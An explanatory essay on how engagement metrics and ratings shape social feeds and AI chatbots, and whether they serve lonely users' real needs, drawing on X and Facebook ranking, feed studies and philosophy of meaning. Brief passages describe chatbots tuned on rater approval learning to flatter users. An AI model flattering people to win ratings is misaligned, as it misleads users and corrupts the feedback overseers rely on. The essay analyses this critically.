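# Engagement metrics and the need for meaningful connection in AI products

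## What AI products optimise and what people come to them for

An engagement metric measures how people use a product, such as how often they click, reply or send messages, how long a session lasts, and whether they return the next day. Companies that run social media feeds, chat assistants and companion apps use these metrics and users' ratings to decide which changes to keep. Many people open the same products because they are lonely or upset, or want someone to understand them. A product can score well on engagement without meeting that need. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how often this happens and what to do about it.

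Suppose a woman whose health keeps her at home opens ChatGPT at nine in the evening and writes about her day. The replies are warm and quick. At half past ten she gives the last one a thumbs-up and goes to bed, and she comes back the next night. The company records a ninety-minute session, perhaps sixty messages, a positive rating and a return visit, which most product teams would count as a success. This example is invented, but one isolated respondent to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of American users, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs."

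The log contains little evidence about the woman beyond the fact that she kept typing and liked at least one reply. She may have slept well and called her sister in the morning, skipped the call because she had already talked through her day, or lain awake as lonely as before. The numbers would be the same in each case. They would look worse if she had needed only ten minutes before closing the app to phone a friend.

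Companies present such counts as good news. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first 28 days, a measure it calls "depth". OpenAI offers this among its signs that AI is "benefiting a large swath of humanity". That may be true, as the same users had also doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, which suggests that many of them had found new uses. But a message count cannot distinguish those people from someone who has started to rely on the product and gets little from it.

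### How a feed ranks posts

A feed has more posts than anyone can read, so software ranks them. It gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely the viewer is to react to each one in various ways. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the formula on most platforms is mainly a weighted sum of this kind.

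In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the weights it was using. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds about sixty predictions per post in the code. Four of the weights are enough to show the arithmetic. The two posts below and the viewer's chances of reacting to them are made up.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance, post A | Points, post A | Chance, post B | Points, post B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
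| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Total | | | 0.117 | | 0.166 |

Post B goes on top, although this viewer is less likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. The chance of a reply decides the matter. (The real system then adjusts the totals, for instance by cutting the score of posts from strangers by a quarter.)

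As JOPR points out, the weights multiply predicted chances, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. The viewer performs all the listed reactions on the screen, within seconds or minutes of seeing the post.

Readers can also learn little about a formula's effects from its publication. When Twitter released an earlier version, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* called the release a first for a major platform, but noted that only Twitter could know how one boost affected a post's reach, and only if it had run an A/B test. In an A/B test, a company gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results.

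### How developers tune a chatbot

A chatbot writes its answers rather than ranking existing posts, so the tuning happens mostly in training. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it to produce "good" responses. In the second stage, they may show it example answers to imitate, or they may train a second model to grade responses and reward the first for high grades. The grader usually learns from people's choices between two answers. For some questions, such as sums, a program can check the answer.

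Companies can also use ratings from ordinary users. Every reply on Claude's website has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and pressing either one sends the conversation to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic need not use the rating directly as a reward. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes selecting conversations sent this way in which older models had flattered the user, and checking whether newer models did better.

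Companies can also A/B test a new model or a new set of instructions, just as they would a new button, and the result depends on which metric they choose. Much of this evaluation covers short periods. Developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people use them for months, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

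### Proxies, and three kinds of objective

All of these numbers are proxies, quantities that someone can measure and uses in place of the thing they care about. A likely reply stands in for interest, a thumbs-up for help, and a return visit for value. Using proxies is reasonable, since server logs don't record whether an evening with the product did somebody good. But according to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

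X's use of replies to rank posts is a small example. People tend to reply to posts that interest them, so a likely reply is a reasonable sign of a good post, and X gave replies a high weight. That gave people a reason to write posts that beg for replies. X came to distrust the measure, and in November 2026 it added labels for such posts. Its description of one label reads "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, thinks the rule is probably live but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

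Training a chatbot is a search for whatever raises its score. If raters enjoy flattery, a flattering answer scores as well as a useful one, without anyone having to game the score.

A company might aim for engagement, user approval or outcomes for the user. Engagement means time spent and return visits, while approval means responses such as a thumbs-up. An outcome is something the product achieved for the user, such as getting her to write a letter she had been putting off, or a lower score on a loneliness questionnaire a month later. A product can easily achieve one of these without the others. People scroll for an hour through posts that annoy them, which is engagement without approval. A quick, correct answer earns approval and ends the session. Somebody can also enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening for months and remain just as lonely.

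Outcome measures are proxies too. A loneliness score is based on answers to a questionnaire, and a company that trained a product to improve those answers would be subject to Goodhart's law. Outcome measures are also more expensive to collect than clicks and ratings, which accumulate as people use the product. To learn how someone is doing a month later, a company has to ask them, often about parts of life in which its product plays no role.

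### Companions and assistants

Companion products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are apps sold as a friend, partner or confidant. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are meant for many tasks, which may not include emotional support. Anthropic, for example, says it did not design Claude for emotional support and connection.

Companion apps and assistants earn money in somewhat different ways. Companion apps commonly give away basic chat and charge a subscription for more, so the bond is a large part of what the customer pays for. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker and OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement (Shimabukuro, 2026). Assistants also sell subscriptions, to individuals and businesses. On a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of chat adds computing costs but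 no revenue, so in principle the company cares more about renewals than about time spent chatting. Advertising gives it a reason to want longer chats, because each further message is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI has begun building an advertising business, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that consumer ChatGPT use is shifting from work towards personal tasks, which could help that business.

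People's use of AI as an assistant overlaps with their use of it as a companion. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, and found that humanlike qualities such as emotional resonance drew people to both products. The users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant, but increasingly also as a companion. When they used it for companionship, they nearly always spoke aloud. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed long coaching or counselling conversations with Claude occasionally turn into companionship, though the person had not come for that.

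### How many people do this

Kirk and colleagues asked a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults about their habits before enrolling them in a month-long trial of friendlier and colder chatbots. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of the people who had done so in the past year, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used AI built for companionship. The 33% figure may be slightly high, because people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the average adult.

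Estimates from 2026 of how many Americans use AI for companionship differ mostly because their definitions differ. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but this includes anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves. Within that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or roughly 10% and 5% of adult internet users. These shares are very close to those in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Young adults are well above the average, with one in five Americans under 30 getting emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

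Chat logs suggest that a much smaller share of use is personal. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, used software to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages by topic and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

Both findings can be true, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of messages. If 100 people each send 1,000 messages a year, and 33 of them send 60 about their feelings or relationships, a little over one a week, those messages make up 1,980 of the 100,000, or about 2%. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns among 625 regular ChatGPT users. Only 20.2% said they had never used AI for social purposes, yet relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

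The 1.9% figure may also be too low. The researchers drew one message from each sampled conversation, so a long conversation seems to have counted no more than a single question, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than transactional ones. They also sorted the messages by topic, so a request for help with a message to an estranged brother could be counted as personal writing, and self-care has its own category under practical guidance. The sample also left out under-18s, people who were not logged in, those who had opted out of sharing data for training, and any conversation the user had deleted. People probably delete their most private conversations more often than others.

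People may not describe their own use of AI products very well in self-reports. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* summarises a survey of Character.AI users in which 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

Newer figures do not yet show a clear trend. *Claude for Affective Use* reports that 2.9% of Claude conversations in Anthropic's earlier study were emotional. In spring 2026, Anthropic classed about 6% of conversations as requests for personal guidance, but the two shares are not directly comparable because the second category includes careers and personal finance. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance requests, or about 0.7% of all conversations.

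ChatGPT's consumer plans carried about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the 1.9% that concerned someone's relationships or inner life came to some 50 million a day. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Because these personal messages are a small share of the total, a change that handles them badly but speeds up the rest will probably improve a product's average scores. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* notes that a system tuned to finish tasks fast may suit a distressed person poorly, while one that encourages long conversations carries its own risks when the subject is health or a major life decision.

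## Does engagement show what people want?

The woman who wrote to ChatGPT until half past ten could have stopped after ten minutes, and she came back the next evening. A defender of engagement metrics would argue that she had other ways to spend the time and chose this one.

Economists call a want that they infer from someone's behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is what the person says when someone asks. The argument for engagement as an objective relies on revealed preferences alone, and it has three steps:

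1. People do what they want to do.
2. So a record of what they do shows what they want.
3. So when people use a product more, it is serving them better.

These steps are fine as rules of thumb. Someone who cooks from the same recipe app four nights a week almost certainly likes it. But a company that makes engagement its target applies the argument to thousands of design decisions, and if the steps are slightly wrong in the same direction each time, the errors add up.

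People do not always do what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan first posted in 2022, describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills. The guest may love chips, or he may have eaten them because they were within reach and hoped someone would move the bowl. In the second case, the well-meaning host has made things worse by refilling it.

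Kleinberg and colleagues ask what would happen to a platform run solely for its users' welfare if its operators could observe only those users' behaviour. This sets aside the companies' motives, which critics of social media often blame.

### A user with two selves

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos, and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, taking into account the later items that the user would view on impulse. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants.

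The model needs four quantities:

- *v* is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the worth of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

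A visit then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of it. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net worth of *v* − *W*. After that the user has had enough, but she stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps finding things it likes, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs her *W*, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

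Net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Mean session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Raising either *q* or *p* makes the session longer, and the platform sees only the length. But a higher *q* leaves the user better off, provided the items are worth more to her than her time, while a higher *p* leaves her worse off.

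In this simplified case with made-up numbers, the user wants exactly one item, which is worth 3 units to her after subtracting the value of her time. Each later item leaves her 0.5 units worse off. (In the formulas, *q* is 0, *v* is 3.5 and *W* is 0.5.) The last column shows a different user, who has no impulsive self and gains 3 units from every item she sees.

| Chance of continuing after each item | Mean session | Net value if she wanted one item | Net value if she wanted them all |
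| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 items | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 items | 1 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 10 items | −1.5 | 30 |

For instance, with a 0.8 chance of continuing, the user who wanted one item gets 3 units from it and then loses 0.5 on each additional item. She averages four more items, which leaves her with 1 unit. Her session lengths have the same average and spread as the other user's, so a company couldn't tell the two kinds of user apart by session length, even with a million sessions recorded.

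The −1.5 is what she would get from the visit if she made it, but in the model she foresees the loss and stays away. She breaks even when the chance of continuing is six in seven and the mean session is seven items. So if the platform made its content steadily more moreish, her sessions would grow from two items to five to seven, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They also prove that, whatever numbers are chosen, if only moreishness changes, the longest sessions come at the point where the user gains nothing.

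In practice, a more gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose that in the same example the first item is worth 3 units when the chance of continuing is zero, 4 when it is 0.5, 4.6 when it is 0.8 and 4.8 when it is 0.9. The net value of a visit then rises from 3 to 3.5 before falling to 2.6 and 0.3. Engagement and welfare rise together at first, but welfare then falls as engagement keeps rising. A company that surveyed its users after the first change would find them happier, but would be wrong to conclude that it should keep making its videos more gripping.

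Engagement can also mislead when users have no trouble controlling themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content isn't the best for users, then either it is more moreish or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. To illustrate the latter, they describe someone looking for a video on how to pair headphones with a phone. One clear video would serve her best, but five poor ones would keep her watching longer. She would want to watch each of them because she still wouldn't have her answer.

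By the same mathematics, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is worth about the same. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

The model can't measure how much of a real feed is salad. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real people have anything like these two sets of preferences. The researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained software on the answers to predict both, then used it to recommend one article each to new participants. For comparison, some of the 6,488 people in this main experiment got a random article instead.

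The two kinds of recommendation differed for 2,504 people. Of those offered the article that the software predicted they actually wanted, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered their ideal one. Everyone then had to read the article they had been offered. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 against 3.52) but said that the "ideal" ones left them better off (3.91 against 3.20). So clicks did track enjoyment. That also counts a little against the model's assumption that only the reflective self's view matters, since most people would include enjoyment in a good life.

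### Asking people about their feeds

Ranked feeds are a success by the standard of revealed preference. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with its ranked feed than with a chronological one. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* summarises a later trial of nearly 5,000 users, in which engagement was also higher with the ranked "For You" feed.

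Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension covered each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

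The chronological tweets are a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that may have been because users chose to follow angry people. Studies of YouTube similarly found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, after many critics had blamed its recommendations for leading viewers there.

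Overall, participants wanted the tweets ranked by the algorithm only slightly more than the chronological ones. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. For political tweets, participants wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also made readers angrier (0.27), though a little happier too (0.12).

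Given these results, extra time on the platform is weak evidence that people were getting much more of what they wanted. But the results don't show that the ranking was generally bad for users. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they were reacting to single tweets, so the feelings they reported may have passed within minutes.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the ten they most wanted. The resulting feed was less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's, and less partisan. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. The new feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. This suggests that people's stated preferences favoured calmer tweets than their behaviour did, but not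 noticeably fairer ones. The re-ranking chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement. A platform could choose from far more, so a feed built this way at full scale might look quite different.

The algorithm may also have reflected factors other than engagement. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the data using a politically balanced subset of 376 participants. Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and in the ranked feeds of 179. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility in the ranked feed, and so did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted. High predicted engagement could explain all of these results, but so could something else in the system.

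In a more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and had them rate how important each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, was to them. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then worked out which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post from a followed account into the "For You" feed.

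They compared these rankings of values using a correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. People's own values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was mainly among Democrats, whose correlation with the amplified values was −0.229, compared with −0.041 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. The algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed conformity to rules, security or tradition, and to hold back those that expressed caring or dependability, though these effects were small.

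Epstein and colleagues think replies are the likely cause. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, explains in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a sign that they want more.

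This is a direct problem for inferring what people want from their behaviour. A woman who spends twenty minutes telling a stranger he is wrong wanted to reply, but that doesn't show she wants to encounter ten more strangers like him tomorrow.

The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. The engagement data covered 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies depends on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Their study also measured something further from what people want than Milli's did, because someone can care deeply about tradition without wanting to read about it online. That may be why Milli found that the ranked feed did slightly better overall, while Epstein found that it ran against people's values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*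 (2025) let people choose the values for their own feed, and its result fell between the two, as the resulting order was unrelated to the order of their engagement feed.

X has accepted much of the diagnosis. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who wrote that predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke people on purpose). Bier said that X had since given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold, but he did not say whether users were happier.

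### Facebook's attempt to count meaning

Eight years earlier, Facebook had also tried to favour friends, and it too had done so by counting replies.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift their goal from helping people find relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that social media can be good for people when they use it to connect with those they care about (GBH, 2018). He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Writing for Facebook, Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and move those up the feed. It would keep demoting "engagement-bait" because goading people into commenting did not count as meaningful interaction.

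Internal documents that reached the press in 2021 describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in their *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, that the company wanted to reverse the decline. The two motives are compatible, and Zuckerberg had said openly that he thought the change would be good for the business in the long run.

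Facebook gave itself little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into a number it could target. Metz describes the resulting point system in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (CNN Business). A like scored 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a share without added text scored 5. A "significant" comment, meaning one with about five or more different words, scored 30. Facebook then multiplied the total according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

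Facebook made a serious attempt to measure meaning by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It learned that who responded mattered more to them than how, which supported the multipliers for closeness. But the company also drew on experiments that measured what keeps people active, in which it gave some posts extra likes or comments and predicted how many more posts people would write as a result. And a reshare with a few words added scored 30, although many surveyed users put little value on having their posts reshared.

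A comment's score on the scale did not depend on its content. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), while a like had a basic score of 1.

Within months, people who posted for a living had noticed the change. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that one of his site's most successful posts was a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. His staff felt under pressure to make bad content. Political parties in several countries made similar complaints. Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. When they surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many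 felt their feeds had got worse.

Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and a politician who runs a nasty campaign has an incentive to blame an algorithm. One internal memo also recorded a benefit, which was that users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the effect of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

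The new metric did what the business needed. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Reports differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz say it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note that reported people spending more time looking at their feeds. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. According to the manager who briefed him, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the metric. By then the company was protecting its "meaningful social interactions" metric whether or not it counted interactions that were meaningful.

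Facebook disputed the story. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of deliberately mischaracterising the company's aims and inventing motives for its leaders. A spokeswoman told CNN that the metric was no "sea change", since Facebook already used likes, comments and shares in ranking, and that the company kept refining it. Facebook did make large corrections. An "angry" emoji originally counted for 5 points, and by late 2020 the company planned to cut that to zero. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on whether someone was likely to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for such sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

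Even a well-meaning company that took comments as a sign of connection would have made much the same mistake. Two sisters planning their father's birthday and two strangers insulting each other both produce a thread of long comments.

### What can be said for counting behaviour

Surveys are the obvious alternative to engagement data, but they have problems too. They yield far less data than logs do, by orders of magnitude according to Kleinberg and colleagues, and people get tired of answering. Milli's participants were paid to answer several questions about each of some twenty tweets, which would be too much to ask of users every day.

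Behaviour is also harder to fake. People can easily tell a researcher that they would like more investigative journalism, but reading it takes an hour. What people say often fails to predict what they do, which is partly why economists have traditionally preferred revealed preferences. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished between posts that tend to draw engagement and posts that they thought an ideal feed should put first. Some of their answers reflected a reasonable concern about what other people ought to see, which isn't quite the same as wanting to read it themselves.

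Users may seldom fake their behaviour, but others can provoke it, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party did. Survey answers are much harder for publishers to manipulate.

The feed studies also support a stronger defence of engagement metrics than their supporters usually make. In Epstein's study, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted matched their values. Replies did not, and the platform had given replies the greatest weight. This evidence suggests that a company could learn a good deal about what people want from their behaviour if it gave more weight to deliberate choices, such as following an account, and less to reactions.

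Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over months, is probably the best behavioural measure of value. People may spend an evening on a compelling feed, but they will leave if they regret enough of those evenings. A Facebook employee said in an internal training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Some evidence supports this. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. In Khambatta's experiment, people who got their ideal article clicked less but were slightly more inclined to use the service again (3.48 against 3.30 out of 7). This result measures their intention after one article, not whether they came back.

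Other evidence gives less reason to think that engagement shows what people want. Because platforms test their rankings for retention, Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, but half of that prediction was wrong. At Facebook in 2018, the number of daily users was rising while many surveyed users said their feeds had got worse.

The two-selves model helps explain how this can happen. In the model, a user leaves only when a visit is worth less to her than staying away. Otherwise she keeps coming back, whether she gains a great deal or almost nothing. Falling retention can therefore be a sign that a product has become worse than the alternatives, but retention is a poor measure of how much good the product does. Even that sign depends on the user foreseeing the downsides of a visit, and people who open an app out of habit may not think about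 them.

How strict the test is also depends on what else the person could be doing, which is the *W* in the formulas. Someone with friends nearby and a weekly choir will spend her evening on a product only if it offers quite a lot. For someone who is housebound and rarely gets calls, *W* is close to zero, so she might still return every night to a chatbot that gives her very little. She may be slightly better off for it, but her return shows only that the conversation was better than an empty evening, which is a low standard for a product she opened because she was lonely.

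## Emotional needs, and whether software can meet them

A better standard for that evening would start from what the woman needs, which may not be what she wants or prefers. A want is a pull towards something, such as one more reply. A preference ranks one thing above another. She may prefer chatting to watching television, and might prefer phoning her sister to either if she stopped to think. She needs something if she will fare badly without it, whatever her opinion of it, just as someone with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it.

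A want can work against a need. A widower may want his neighbours to leave him alone, yet get worse the longer they do. Logs record something close to wants, and researchers can ask about preferences in surveys, but to establish a need they have to show that people do worse without it.

### What counts as an emotional need

In *The Need to Belong* (1995), the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary made the best-known case that company is an emotional need. They proposed that people need at least a few lasting relationships that combine frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a stable bond in which each person cares how the other is doing. Either feature alone leaves people only partly satisfied. For example, a soldier posted abroad may have a loving marriage but very little contact with their spouse, and a bartender may talk to dozens of customers a night without being close to any of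 them.

A chatbot easily supplies frequent, pleasant contact, and does so more reliably than most friends. The bond is the difficult part.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory lists three psychological needs. Autonomy means making choices that are really one's own. Competence means being able to do things and to change one's circumstances. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, relatedness, as "the experience of belonging and feeling socially connected".

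The wording of that last definition matters. If relatedness is an experience, a product that reliably makes someone feel connected has met the need. But if people need a bond of mutual concern, as Baumeister and Leary thought, the feeling isn't enough, and something at the other end must also care about them. This difference used to matter little in practice because a person who made you feel cared for year after year usually did care, but a chatbot can produce the feeling whether or not there is any care behind it.

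### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk and colleagues use the three needs to think about AI systems that people grow attached to. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people want or value. The usual methods treat a person's goals as fixed in advance, so the system can learn them and the person can judge how well it meets them. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with a system changes both the person's goals and how they judge the system. They call for "socioaffective alignment", which means fitting a system to human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other.

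Suppose that six months of a chatbot's patient replies make a woman less tolerant of her sister, who interrupts. She will then want to use the chatbot more and will rate it more highly, and both changes will look like evidence that it suits her. Her needs should change less than her tastes, so they are a steadier standard for judging the chatbot.

Each need raises its own dilemma. For competence, help now may come at the expense of skill later. A chatbot that writes all of a user's awkward emails saves her an evening of worry, but may leave her no better at writing them. For autonomy, Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard in practice to tell whether a change of mind is really the user's own or was caused by the system. For relatedness, company from software has to fit alongside company from people, and it may make people seem like harder work.

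The framework gives developers questions to ask, but no way to weigh the needs when they conflict. For example, making a chatbot deliberately less helpful so that users keep their skills might support their competence but somewhat reduce their autonomy.

Kirk and colleagues also say that it is "largely irrelevant" whether the AI feels it is in a relationship, because the user's perception makes the relationship significant. This is well supported as a claim about the relationship's influence on the user. They recall that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work for months on ELIZA, a simple chatbot he built in the 1960s, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. But a relationship can change how someone feels and behaves without giving them what they need from it.

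### Meaning and the experience machine

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what makes a life meaningful. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that meaning comes from active engagement in things of worth. The person has to care about what she is doing, and it has to be worth caring about by some standard other than her own approval. Wolf doubts, for example, that a woman whose world revolves around her pet goldfish meets the second condition.

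Richard Taylor had defended a rival view in *Good and Evil* (1970), using the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. Taylor imagines that the gods take pity on him and give him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. Taylor thinks this makes Sisyphus's life as meaningful as a life can be, because meaning comes from a person's own interest in what he does. Wolf would say that Sisyphus is now contented but his work is as pointless as before.

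If Taylor is right, a woman who treasures her evenings with a chatbot is the only judge of whether they mean anything. For Wolf, it depends on how she spends them. Working out how to make peace with her brother is worth an evening, and the chatbot may help her do it. Devoting herself to the chatbot's happiness is worth much less if the chatbot can't be happy. Taylor's view has an awkward consequence for products. In his example, the gods give Sisyphus the desire to roll stones. A company could similarly give its customers a desire to use its product, and they would have little ground for complaint on Taylor's account.

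In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tests whether feelings are all that matter by imagining a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

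Like Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates whatever life a person wants, a companion app offers the feeling of friendship without, on the usual view, a friend. But the analogy fails in an important way, because most users know that they are talking to software. People probably dislike the idea of the machine partly because they would believe something false and partly because they would give up everything else. Neither reason applies to someone who chats with an app for an hour and then calls her sister. She also really does put her day into words during that hour.

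People's refusals to plug in may be weak evidence anyway. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life one already has.

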